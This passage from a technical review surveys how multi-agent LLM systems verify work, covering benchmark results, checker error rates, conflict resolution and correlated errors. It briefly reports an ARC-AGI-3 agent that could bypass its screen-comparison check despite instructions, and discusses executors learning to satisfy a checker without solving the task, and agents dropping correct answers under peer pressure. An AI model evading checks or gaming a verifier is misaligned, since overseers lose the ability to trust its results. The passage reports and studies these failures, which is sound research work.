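| HumanEval | 81.10 | 90.24 | 78.88 | 88.96 | 93.92 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 27.03 | 36.49 | 28.38 | 28.38 | 40.54 |
| GSM8K | 90.00 | 91.80 | 57.20 | 87.00 | 93.60 |
| Olympiads | 25.00 | 40.80 | 21.40 | 29.00 | 41.20 |

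VeriMAP came first on all five, but some of the leads are small. The BigCodeBench-Hard test set has 74 tasks, so 40.54% against 28.38% is a difference of nine tasks, and the lead over GPT-4.1 working alone is three tasks. On Olympiads, VeriMAP scored 41.2% and GPT-4.1 alone scored 40.8%, a difference of two problems in 500. With planning and checking, a weak executor was about as good at competition mathematics as GPT-4.1 alone.

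Some of the lead over the generic verifier also has little to do with checking. Xu and colleagues ran both systems in a single pass, where, by their description, a failed check led to neither a retry nor a new plan. VeriMAP still led on Olympiads by 32.0% to 23.6%, about two thirds of its full lead. This remaining lead probably comes from better plans, and Xu and colleagues suggest that having to write tests improves the plan. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the single-pass lead was less than 3 points, so most of the advantage there depended on acting on failed checks.

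One competition problem illustrates what a well-aimed check can catch. It asks whether some real number x fails to solve (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0 for every value of a. Collecting the terms that contain a gives

x⁴ + x³ − 2x² + a(x⁴ − 3x² − 4) = 0

The value of a has no effect when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens at x = 2 and x = −2. At x = 2 the left side is 16, so 2 is never a solution. At x = −2 it is 0, so −2 is always a solution and is not a valid answer. The executors in both systems first accepted both numbers. The generic judge received only the previous step's result and missed the mistake. VeriMAP's plan also supplied the first step's result, and a Python function detected the error, which the executor corrected on its next attempt.

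Xu and colleagues counted how often the checks themselves were wrong:

| Dataset | Wrong output passed: VeriMAP | Wrong output passed: generic | Right output flagged: VeriMAP | Right output flagged: generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 21.24% | 18.80% | 4.81% | 14.20% |
| HumanEval | 2.14% | 13.51% | 18.57% | 0.68% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 22.97% | 71.62% | 21.62% | 0.00% |
| GSM8K | 6.40% | 12.80% | 0.40% | 1.80% |
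| Olympiads | 55.40% | 65.40% | 1.00% | 1.40% |

These figures appear to be shares of all tasks, not of the wrong or right outputs alone. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the team with the generic verifier solved 28.38% of the tasks, and the verifier passed a wrong program on the other 71.62%, which means it accepted every wrong program. VeriMAP was stricter. If these figures come from the same runs as the scores, its functions flagged 27 of the 44 wrong programs, but also 16 of the 30 right ones. Of the 31 programs that passed, 17 were wrong. The figures for Olympiads are even less encouraging, because nearly all the wrong answers that remained at the end had passed. They presumably leave out errors that VeriMAP caught and repaired earlier, so they understate how many errors the checks caught.

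The type of verification function seems to matter. VeriMAP ran about 14 Python functions per task on BigCodeBench-Hard. On MultiHopRAG it relied almost entirely on plain-language functions and passed slightly more wrong outputs than the generic judge.

With other planners, VeriMAP sometimes did worse than a single agent. On HumanEval, it scored 89.0% with o3 as planner, while o3 alone scored 95.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it scored 87.6% on HumanEval and 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone scored 95.7% and 84.4%. GPT-4o-mini still carried out the tasks, so the losses may come from using a weaker executor. Xu and colleagues also suggest that when a model already does a task very well, writing a good plan for it may be harder than doing it. Both planners helped on Olympiads, where o3's score rose from 58.6% to 68.4%.

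The conference version of *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the planner never saw the benchmarks' own tests. It also adds a run with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. But all the models in the main tables are now old, and no independent team seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones.

*Fat-Cat* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs every planned action with a condition, and a separate agent called the Watcher checks the result against it. Three matching errors in a row lead to a new plan. Fat-Cat also has a library of strategies and a different way of storing memory, so its overall scores don't show how much the conditions contribute.

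### A planner that inspects typed results

Criteria written in advance cover only the problems the planner foresaw. A planner can instead judge each result as it arrives. To make this practical, some systems have executors return typed results, which have fixed fields that each hold a set kind of content.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes how Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, checks its output during long research tasks. The planner, Claude Opus 4.6, sets a step, and a very small model classifies the step and chooses an executor for it. When the executor's tools return raw text, another small model sorts it into four fields: the value, a citation, a confidence flag and the type of error, if any. The planner compares these fields with the original task before it commits to the next step, and it can add steps to recover from a problem.

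In the revenue example, the second executor might return 5,000, with the customer register as its source, high confidence and no error. If the planner failed to define "active", it could infer from the source that the number covers everyone who ever registered. It could then correct its plan, because it still has the user's request. This works only if the executor cites the table or query, not just the database.

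The planner revised its plan on about 38% of tasks, mostly because a source had failed. A failed source is easy to detect because the error field shows it. The paper has much less evidence on whether the planner notices a value that is plausible but wrong.

Dastidar tested the system on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need web searches and other tools. It answered 124 correctly, or 75.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.0 to 81.1%. The company's estimates for simpler versions suggest where that score came from:

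| Version | GAIA score |
|---|---|
| Base model with minimal tools | about 60% |
| Planner and executors added | about 70% |
| Choice of model for each step added | about 74% |
| Full system with inspection and replanning | 75.2% |

Dividing the work accounts for far more of the gain than inspecting the results. The last step adds about 1 point, much less than the 13-point width of the confidence interval, and the earlier figures come from internal runs whose selection rules nobody recorded. Dastidar accepts that the data can't cleanly isolate the effect of inspection.

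The GAIA answers are also public. Seven of the correct runs came across a web address linked to the benchmark, usually in a list of search results, and counting all seven as failures lowers the score to 70.9%. Dastidar founded and runs the company, and nobody outside it has replicated the results. But he reports several things that count against the product, including a correction to the company's earlier claim of 77.6%, which had mixed single attempts with the best of several.

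The paper's most detailed measurements come from Leni's spreadsheet checker, which doesn't involve the planner. After the main model edits a workbook, LibreOffice recalculates every formula, and a small trained model compares the new values with the task. The loop ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the resulting workbooks contained errors. The checker flagged 8 of those 40 (20%), and the system repaired 6. The checker raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks, which puts its underlying false alarm rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

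The full system scored 91.25% on this benchmark (interval 88.1% to 93.6%). Without the recalculation loop it scored 89.75%, and the bare model scored 80.25%. Here too, checking contributed much less than the rest of the design. In one trial, the main model compared the values itself instead of leaving this to the small model, and the number of repaired tasks fell from 6 to 2.

Fixed fields may reduce an agent's accuracy. Yang and colleagues stored an agent's working memory in different formats and tested it on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts. The agent scored 74.2% with nested JSON and 86.0% with Markdown, a light format of headings and ordinary text. The study changed the format of the agent's whole memory, not just its results. YAML, which also has named fields, reached 83.9%, so nesting fields in brackets may be more of a problem than having fields at all.

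### Stopping when a prediction fails

A plan can also include the expected outcome. Zhu and colleagues had their executor write short predictions in words. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) uses a program that predicts every character on the screen.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the scoring penalises wasted moves. Rodionov's system works through each game as follows:

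1. A coding agent writes a Python program, called a world model, that simulates the game as the agent currently understands it.
2. A verifier runs the world model against every observation so far and reports any that it fails to reproduce.
3. The agent searches inside the world model for a sequence of actions that should complete the level.
4. A separate program carries out the sequence in the real game. After each action it compares the predicted screen with the real one and stops at once if they differ.
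5. The agent treats the difference as an error in its world model and corrects the model before it continues.

Here a single language-model agent writes both the world model and the plan, and an ordinary program executes the plan and does the comparison. A planner agent and an executor agent could use the same check, with the planner maintaining the world model.

With GPT-5.5, the system completed 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58.12% on a score that measures efficiency relative to people. With GPT-5.4, it completed 8 and averaged 41.29%. Rodionov didn't run a clean comparison without the prediction check, so it isn't clear how much the check contributed to these results. In early trials, simpler versions seemed to do about as well, but he discarded those results because some agents in the old test setup could reach outside information. The agent could also bypass the program that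 compares the screens, although its prompt included an instruction not to.

A world model can match every past screen and still be wrong about a situation that hasn't come up yet. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong model and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives. Results varied a lot from run to run. In one game, GPT-5.5 used 1,586 actions without finishing the first level, while GPT-5.4 had completed four levels of it. Rodionov suggests keeping several competing models, or choosing actions whose results could prove the current model wrong.

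Some robots use a less exact version of the same check. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) describes a system that plans a long run of movements and uses a small verifier to compare them with the current camera image. It succeeded in 83.0% of trials, but in only 73.7% when the verifier had the image but no information from the planning stage. A version that carried out 64 planned actions with no check couldn't recover from a bad grasp. Planning again every 8 actions avoided this but took much more computation.

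In the revenue example, the planner can't predict the exact answer, but it could predict a range. If the company had previously reported about 190 euros per active customer, the planner might expect between 170 and 220. An answer of 120 would then stop the work, even though the executor had followed the plan exactly. A prediction can expose a wrong plan in this way only if it comes from a source other than the plan. A planner that divided the earlier revenue of 540,000 euros by 5,000 registered customers would expect about 108, so 120 would look normal. The range of 170 to 220 would also fail to catch 180, the answer based on the wrong quarter.

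### What each method can test and what it costs

| | Criteria written in advance | Inspection of typed results | Prediction of what should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can test | Conditions the planner thought to write down | Anything that shows in the fields, including surprises | Any difference from the expected outcome |
| Main cost | Writing the checks, running them and retrying | A decision by the planner after every step | Building something that predicts well enough |
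| If the criterion is wrong | Right outputs fail, or the planner's mistake passes | The planner sends sound work in the wrong direction | Sound work stops, or a wrong model seems confirmed |
| If the criterion is too weak | Wrong outputs pass | A plausible wrong value goes unnoticed | The error stays inside the expected range |

Python functions cost almost nothing to run, while plain-language functions need a model call each time they run. On HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP spent much less on verification than the team with the generic judge, because most of its checks were code. Its stricter checks also caused more retries. Xu and colleagues put the extra cost at about a tenth of a cent per task at the prices of the models they used.

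*VReAct* saves money by running its program checks first and using model judges only on work that passes. The choice of judge affects the cost even more. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) ran one verifier on several recent models and measured its accuracy by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.96 for $297.69, while GPT-5.6 Luna reached 0.91 for $7.80, less than a thirtieth of the price.

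Inspection after every step requires many calls to the planner, which is usually the most expensive model. Leni keeps this affordable by using small models for the sorting. The company estimates that these cost 2 to 10% as much as a leading model for the same operation. Rodionov's world models need so much computation before each move that a $200-a-month subscription covered only two to eight games a week.

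Developers must also decide whether to test the final state or the steps that led to it. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants on mobile phones, points out that requiring an exact sequence of steps can reject valid alternatives, while checking only the final state can overlook a required step. The benchmark therefore assigns each task one main type of check before any model attempts it: the tool calls, the change in the database, or the assistant's behaviour towards the user.

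In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often a check on the final state misses invalid tool calls. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote a plan and carried it out on BFCL v3, a benchmark of tasks that take several tool calls. It reached the right final result in 94% of runs, but every tool call was valid in only 47%. It often made an impossible call and recovered later. When a verifier first checked that the tools in the plan existed, that their inputs fitted and that their preconditions held, every call was valid in 94% of runs. A failed call does little harm in a database query but can matter a great deal in a payment.

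### When the criterion itself is faulty

Wrong outputs can pass if a criterion is too weak, and correct outputs can fail if it includes a requirement that isn't part of the task. In the second case, the system spends money repairing correct work.

Dastidar gives a formula for the combined effect. Let p be the probability that a step is right before the check, c the catch rate, r the probability that the system repairs an error it has caught, f the false alarm rate, and b the probability that an unneeded correction spoils a right output. After the check, the step is right with probability

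p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

so checking helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. Suppose that 90% of outputs are right, the check catches 60% of errors and the system repairs half of those. This gains 3 points. If the check also flags 20% of right outputs and a quarter of the resulting corrections do damage, it loses 4.5 points. The system would be better off without the check, although the check catches most errors. False alarms weigh heavily in this example because there are nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones.

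Recent evidence suggests that models' criteria are often too strict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) had 19 models write programs to check the results of 222 agent tasks. Each model received the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task would. *VerifierBench* then ran the checks on 4,993 hidden examples, including valid alternative solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to trick the check.

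The checks the models wrote rejected 79.2 to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. Checks on the state of an environment after a task were the hardest to write and accepted only 27.7% of valid solutions on average.

The high rejection rates are partly misleading, because a check that rejects everything also rejects every mistake. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, such checks produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of the wrongful rejections. A faulty check was therefore usually useless for its task rather than slightly too strict.

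One of these checks was for a task in which a customer wanted to close a credit card account. GPT-6 Astra listed the tools an agent could legitimately use but left out a harmless query about past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the check rejected them all. Another check by the same model, for a shopping task, identified office items by keyword but left out headphones, and it also rejected every valid solution. A check on the revenue example could fail in the same way if it required the executor to use a particular table when another contained the same orders.

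The models could test their checks before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checks by GPT-6 Astra to find out why this hadn't helped. For eight of them, the model had tried only solutions that fitted its mistaken assumption. It submitted the other eight although no test had shown them accepting a complete, correct solution. More reasoning effort barely changed the overall scores.

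One correct output would be enough to show that most of these checks are faulty, but there usually isn't one at the planning stage. VeriMAP can detect the problem only after the executor has failed three times, and it then replaces the whole plan, including the criteria. This can remove an unreasonable criterion, but it can also remove a sound one that was rejecting wrong output.

Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition back to the task's instructions and then testing it with two examples, one that changes something the task allows to vary and one that breaks a real requirement. They haven't measured how well this works. Some developers have the two agents negotiate the criteria before the work begins, as in a coding system from Anthropic. Developers can also reuse parts of plans that have already passed a check. *Soteria* (2026) tested this on airline customer service, using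 a system that formally verifies plans before execution. With a library of verified sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the allowed retries, compared with 38 of 60 when the planner had to write each plan as a whole.

Weak criteria are harder to discover, because nothing fails. Even published benchmarks contain them. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their initial 267 tasks because the benchmarks' own checks or answer keys were defective. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

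## What a disagreement shows and who resolves it

A failed check shows that the plan and the output conflict, but not which of them is wrong. The system still has to find the fault and decide which agent should change its work.

### Two sources detect an error, and a third can locate it

Computer engineers faced this problem long before language models. The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers, and four of them ran the same flight programs on the same input during launch and re-entry. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) describes how these four detected a failure. In each cycle, every computer added up its critical commands and sent the total to the others. Each computer compared the totals it received with its own and voted against any computer whose total differed twice in a row. Two votes were enough to mark a computer as failed on the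 crew's panel.

Comparison can identify a faulty computer among three or four because the healthy ones agree with each other and the faulty one doesn't. When only two are left, each votes against the other. Sklaroff notes that the comparison then reveals a disagreement but not which computer failed, so the computers must also test themselves. The built-in hardware tests alone caught 36.9% of critical faults in the central processor. Adding a timer and a short test program raised this to 88.7%.

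Sklaroff also calculated how accurate these self-tests have to be. If they identify the failed computer only half the time, which is no better than guessing, two computers are no safer than one. The second computer therefore adds safety only if something besides the disagreement helps identify which one failed.

If a planner gets 200 euros per active customer and an executor gets 120, the disagreement alone doesn't show which figure is right. A third agent that also gets 200 would outvote the executor, but voting can fail too. Butler (2008) points out in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* that two simultaneous faults can defeat a three-way vote, that four computers can split two against two, and that a shared cause, such as a software bug, can make all the redundant computers fail together. For example, if the third agent works from a plan that counts registered customers instead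 of active ones, it will probably vote for 120.

### What disagreement proves without an answer key

Disagreement can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts with two judges that grade the same work. If they disagree about any task, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement on every task doesn't show that they are right, because both could be wrong.

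The same reasoning gives a minimum number of errors. Suppose the planner and the executor answer the same 100 questions, each with one right answer, and differ on 30. They have made at least 30 errors between them, so one of them has made at least 15. But one agent could have made all 30, and both could be wrong on any number of the 70 questions where they agree.

Corrada-Emmanuel turns this into an alarm for judges who fall below a chosen standard. A program counts how often each judge gave each grade, then tries every possible make-up of the unknown answer key. If no key would let both judges meet the standard, at least one of them falls short. The example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot quality. GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors each decided which answer in a pair was better:

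| Grader | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Panel | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose each grader must be right on at least 70% of the pairs in each category: true As, true Bs and true ties. The panel chose A 4 times, so it can meet the standard only if the answer key has at most 5 As. It chose a tie 3 times, which allows at most 4 ties. GPT-4 chose B 10 times, which allows at most 14 Bs. Both graders can therefore meet the standard only if there are at most 23 pairs, but there are 25, so at least one grader misses it.

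Corrada-Emmanuel sets the standard at 50% and reports that the alarm goes off there too, but the published counts don't support this. If the answer key had 7 As, 13 Bs and 5 ties, both graders could score above 50% on all three labels. The method is still valid, but the example shows how much it can miss. Measured against the votes of human experts, GPT-4 was right on 1 of 4 As and the panel on 1 of 7 ties, yet their disagreement wasn't enough to prove that either was below 50%.

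Treating a disagreement as an alarm also assumes that each question has a right answer. If the user never decided what "active" means, the two agents can disagree even if neither has miscalculated.

### Four causes of a conflict

A conflict between plan and output can have at least four causes, and each needs a different repair:

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The executor uses the earlier quarter's revenue and returns 180 | The executor repeats the step |
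| Wrong plan | The plan counts registered customers, but the executor counts active ones and returns 200 | The planner corrects the plan |
| Ambiguous plan | "Active" means an open account to the planner and a recent purchase to the executor | The user supplies the definition |
| Faulty comparison | The result is 200 euros, but the checker expects it in thousands | The developer or planner corrects the check |

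The wrong repair can make things worse. If the plan is wrong and the system tells the executor to follow it, the executor will replace 200 with 120.

Repeating the step helps separate some of these causes, because a temporary fault such as a database timeout will often disappear. Butler describes a similar rule for hardware, where a system treats a fault as permanent only if the error persists. A persistent conflict could still come from the plan, the check or an executor that keeps making the same mistake. To tell these apart, the checker needs each number and the definitions and queries behind it.

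### Rules for resolving a conflict

The simplest way to resolve a disagreement is to always use the planner's answer. If both agents work out the answer separately, this rule makes the executor's answer useless. The system delivers the planner's answer whether or not the two agree, so its accuracy is the same as the planner's. Likewise, a rule that always favours the executor makes the system only as accurate as the executor.

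If the planner instead orders the executor to revise, the executor may change the wording but not the substance. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five agents write business reports on 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could order up to two revisions and one from a team whose manager could only comment. The teams otherwise had the same models, tools and data.

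Letting an agent order revisions raised token use by 51.5% and improved none of the quality scores. Five model judges rated the reports with ordered revisions slightly less useful than those without, at 4.62 against 4.72 out of 5. The first drafts were about as direct as the reports from the team without ordered revisions, but the finished reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". A typical revision kept 88% of the previous draft's text. Two human raters preferred the report without ordered revisions in 21 of 39 choices, too few to confirm the model judges' preference.

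Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't show it. In 85 of the 86 reports, every specification from the product listing was already right, so the manager had almost nothing to correct.

Job titles can also settle a dispute regardless of the evidence. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent in a clinical pipeline gave a biased recommendation. The pipeline made either no errors or errors every time, depending on whether later agents received text about that agent's experience. *Belief in Authority* (2026) found that agents in authoritative roles held their positions while agents in ordinary roles shifted, and traced this to the role labels rather than to what the agents said. An executor may therefore give way because the other agent is called a manager.

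A right of appeal lets the executor defend its output. *DIAGPaper* (2026) uses this kind of appeal in reviewing scientific papers. An author agent contests each of a reviewer agent's criticisms with evidence from the paper under review. The exchange ends when the reviewer can't counter the defence, when the two agree that the criticism is partly valid, or when the criticism still scores too low on validity and evidence after three rounds. A persuasive defence can succeed even when the output is wrong.

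An appeal to a higher agent may also change little. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, gave agents real submissions to a machine-learning conference. One agent recommended acceptance or rejection, and a more senior agent then decided with the same submission and reviews in its context. In the hardest version, three vague reviews argued against the submission's real outcome and one specific review argued for it. The senior agent matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. When its instructions told it to decide independently, it still matched in 891 of 939. An appeal would probably be more useful if the second agent decided before seeing the first agent's decision.

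Two results suggest that a third agent is safer for disputes it can check against a record. In the experiment, the final decision followed the vague majority 48% of the time. Agents that had only the paper reached the same verdict 31% of the time, so the reviews did influence the decision. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues planted a false procedural fact in one side's arguments in a court case but left the official record correct. Only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the error, though the models may have remembered some of the cases. A third agent could therefore find out which quarter a query covered more reliably than it could decide which of two market analyses is better.

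A person can provide information that no agent has, such as what the user meant. Asking takes time, and the question has to be one the user can answer. "Should we count everyone who registered, or only those who bought something last quarter?" is much easier to answer than "Is it 120 or 200?"

The system can also replan, as VeriMAP does. This is the right response to a bad plan, but it discards a sound plan if the executor or the check caused the disagreement. A planner that misread the request may also repeat its mistake in the new plan.

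### A critic with a veto

Another option is to let an independent critic reject the work. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at their employer, Isotopes AI. It uses more than 50 agents for financial analysis. A planner writes the plan and acceptance criteria, which the user must approve before work starts. Executors then direct other agents that write code for the task. The code runs in a separate environment, and the agents receive summaries and sample rows, not the full data.

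Specialised critics check the code, the charts and the final output. They usually run on models from a different provider than the agents that wrote the code. Any critic can reject the work on its own, and the team then tries again under the same plan. If the rejections continue, the system asks the user for a new plan. If critics reject the work for conflicting reasons, a person decides.

In one task, the system matched nine invoices against a company's recorded expenses. The code critic detected that the extracted data lacked invoice numbers, dates and amounts. With those fields missing, the later steps would have run with no error message but could have produced wrong matches. The code that read the invoices needed four attempts for one supplier and two for each of two others.

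Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report the results of 522 sessions with real users:

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed all critics at the first attempt | 130 |
| Recovered through the code critic | 337 |
| Recovered through the chart critic | 7 |
| Recovered through the output critic | 7 |
| The user rejected the result | 41 |

The paper claims that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them. This figure comes from the 92.1% of sessions (481) that users didn't reject, but in 130 of those the critics had found nothing to intercept. Of the 392 sessions that needed further attempts, users didn't reject 351 (89.5%).

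The definition of an error is a more serious problem. There was no answer key, so every session that needed another attempt counts as an error, and every result the user didn't reject counts as a success. A retry therefore counts as a rescue even if the critic objected to sound code, and the incorrect 120 euros counts as a success if the user accepted it without noticing the mistake. This means the 89.5% isn't the share of real errors that the critics caught. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms, which matter because each additional critic with a veto is another chance to reject good work.

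The paper also multiplies the share of sessions with errors by the share that escaped each layer of critics, and presents the result, 7.8%, as matching the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. This match isn't independent confirmation, because the terms in (392/522) × (48/392) × (41/48) cancel to 41/522, or 7.9%, whether or not the critics' errors are independent.

The reported overhead of 38.6% is the share of credits spent on attempts after the first in the 392 sessions that needed them. These retries added about 63% to the credits spent on first attempts. The 109 sessions with six or more retries, out of the 392, used 68% of the retry credits.

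In a small comparison, the system found a $40 discrepancy in a set of accounts in 18 of 20 runs, while a single agent found it in 6 of 10. The single agent did worse when told to verify its work, abandoning a correct answer in 3 of 5 trials. These runs cover only one task, and chance could explain the gap between 18 of 20 and 6 of 10.

### Retrying against a fallible check

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues argue that false alarms correct themselves, because valid work tends to be approved after further attempts. But repeated attempts can also get wrong work approved.

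Suppose the executor can't do the task, so every attempt is wrong. The checker misses each wrong attempt with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It rejects three in a row with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. A wrong output therefore passes within three attempts about 66% of the time. In general, if the checker misses a wrong output with probability m, the chance that one passes within k attempts is

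1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

| Chance of missing a wrong output | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 54% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 99.5% |

This result depends on the checker's errors being independent across attempts. If the executor returns the same wrong output each time and the checker is a fixed program, the verdict never changes, so the chance of a wrong pass stays at 30% however many attempts the system allows. But if the executor learns from each rejection how to satisfy the checker without solving the task, the risk can exceed 66%. For example, it is 79% if the checker's chance of missing the error is 30%, 40% and 50% on successive attempts.

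Retries are more useful when the executor can sometimes succeed. Suppose half its attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 30% of the wrong ones. After one attempt, the system has accepted a right answer on 50% of tasks and a wrong one on 15%. After three, it has accepted a right answer on about 74% and a wrong one on about 22%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

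An output that passes only after a retry deserves more suspicion if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the executor always gets the same 80 of 100 tasks right and the other 20 wrong. If the checker accepts every right output, all 80 pass on the first attempt, along with about 6 wrong ones. About 7 more outputs pass on the second and third attempts, and all of them are wrong.

The figures from Isotopes AI fit this pattern. All 41 sessions that users rejected had needed more than one attempt, and users rejected none of the 130 that passed on the first attempt. Difficult tasks probably lead to both retries and dissatisfied users, so this doesn't show that the retries caused the rejections. It does suggest that a system should record how many attempts an output needed before it passed.

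### Agents that give way

Some systems let the agents discuss a conflict until they agree, but the agent that gives way may have been right. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) had models answer a question alone, then answer again after learning that several peers all preferred a different answer. The models that abandoned a correct answer mostly switched to the peers' answer.

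The paper measures two qualities a good partner needs. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it accepts a right answer after making a mistake. As the title indicates, there is a trade-off between them, so telling an executor to keep its answers when challenged may also make it keep its mistakes.

Models differ greatly in how easily they give in to a majority. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for a Gemma model, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for a Llama model. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people conformed in about 32% of the trials where everyone else gave the same wrong answer, but the tests differ too much for a precise comparison. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared models and people directly in group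 discussions and found that the models' changes of mind followed their peers more closely than people's did.

These experiments mostly put one agent against several, whereas a planner and an executor each face only one peer, so the pressure to agree is probably weaker. In a smaller test by Xie and colleagues, agents sided with vague reviews 28% of the time when the majority was two to one and 62% when it was four to one. The planner's authority could partly make up for the lack of a majority.

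Developers can keep a record of any disagreement by saving each agent's answer and reasons before the agents exchange anything. If the executor then changes its answer from 200 to 120 only because the planner answered 120, their agreement is no extra evidence for 120, but the record still shows that they first disagreed.

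## How far the two agents' errors are independent

A pass is good evidence only if the checker would have flagged a wrong output. This is less likely if the checker and the executor tend to fail on the same tasks. Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s, using separately written programs instead of agents. The error rates and correlations in the worked examples here are illustrative, not measured.

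### What a pass and an alarm are worth

Suppose an executor produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. The check has a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Right outputs | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 outputs that pass, 60 are wrong. That is 7.7%, compared with 20% before the check. Of the 220 alarms, 140 are real, or 64%, and the other 80 send sound work back for repair. In general, if w is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

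share of passed outputs that are wrong = w(1 − c) / (w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f))

share of alarms that are real = wc / (wc + (1 − w)f)

If the catch rate is only 35%, 130 wrong outputs pass, making up 15.3% of all passed outputs, and fewer than half of the alarms are real. If the catch rate is 10%, the same as the false alarm rate, 20% of passed outputs are wrong, which is the same share as without the check.

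The catch rate also depends on which errors the checker has to find. A developer who tests a checker by planting random mistakes in good outputs might measure a catch rate of 70%. If the executor's real mistakes are mostly ones the checker would also make, the catch rate in use could be half that. The false alarm rate would not show this drop, because it is measured only on correct outputs.

### When two agents answer separately

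The planner can also work out its own answer, which a program then compares with the executor's. Let p be the error rate of each agent and ρ the correlation of their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always err on the same tasks. To derive the chance that both err, score an agent 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The variance of that score is p(1 − p), and the covariance of the two scores is the chance that both agents err minus p². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so

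P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The comparison misses an error only when both agents give the same wrong answer, because it flags any two answers that differ. In the example with 600,000 euros of revenue, an agent could use the wrong quarter and get 180, count the wrong customers and get 120, or do both and get 108. If these three wrong answers were equally likely and the agents erred independently, two wrong answers would match a third of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match because only one wrong answer is possible.

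The table compares two cases in which each agent is wrong on 20% of tasks. It assumes that every task has one right answer.

| | ρ = 0, wrong answers coincide 1/3 of the time | ρ = 0.5, wrong answers coincide 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents err | 4% | 12% |
| Undetected errors, as a share of all tasks | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Tasks on which the agents disagree | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| Wrong answers among those they agree on | 2.0% | 9.1% |
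| Catch rate for the executor's errors | 93% | 64% |
| False alarm rate for the executor's right answers | 20% | 10% |

Undetected errors are more than five times as common in the right-hand column, although neither agent is less accurate. The agents also disagree less often there, so an operator who only counted alarms would think this system worked better.

A developer can estimate ρ by giving both agents tasks with known answers. If each agent is wrong on 40 of 200 tasks and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 8 of the same tasks. An overlap of 24 tasks gives a correlation of (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. An overlap of 10 or 11 could easily occur by chance.

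### Why separate work doesn't give independent errors

Two agents' errors usually aren't independent, even if the agents never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, which is about N-version programming, where several teams write programs to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. Their argument applies to any two workers who face the same tasks.

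The model starts with the difficulty of each task, written θ(x). It is the share of all the programmers who might have taken the job whose program would fail on input x. If a developer picks two programmers at random and keeps them apart, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². For that one input, the failures are independent. The inputs vary in difficulty, however, and averaging over all of them gives

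P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

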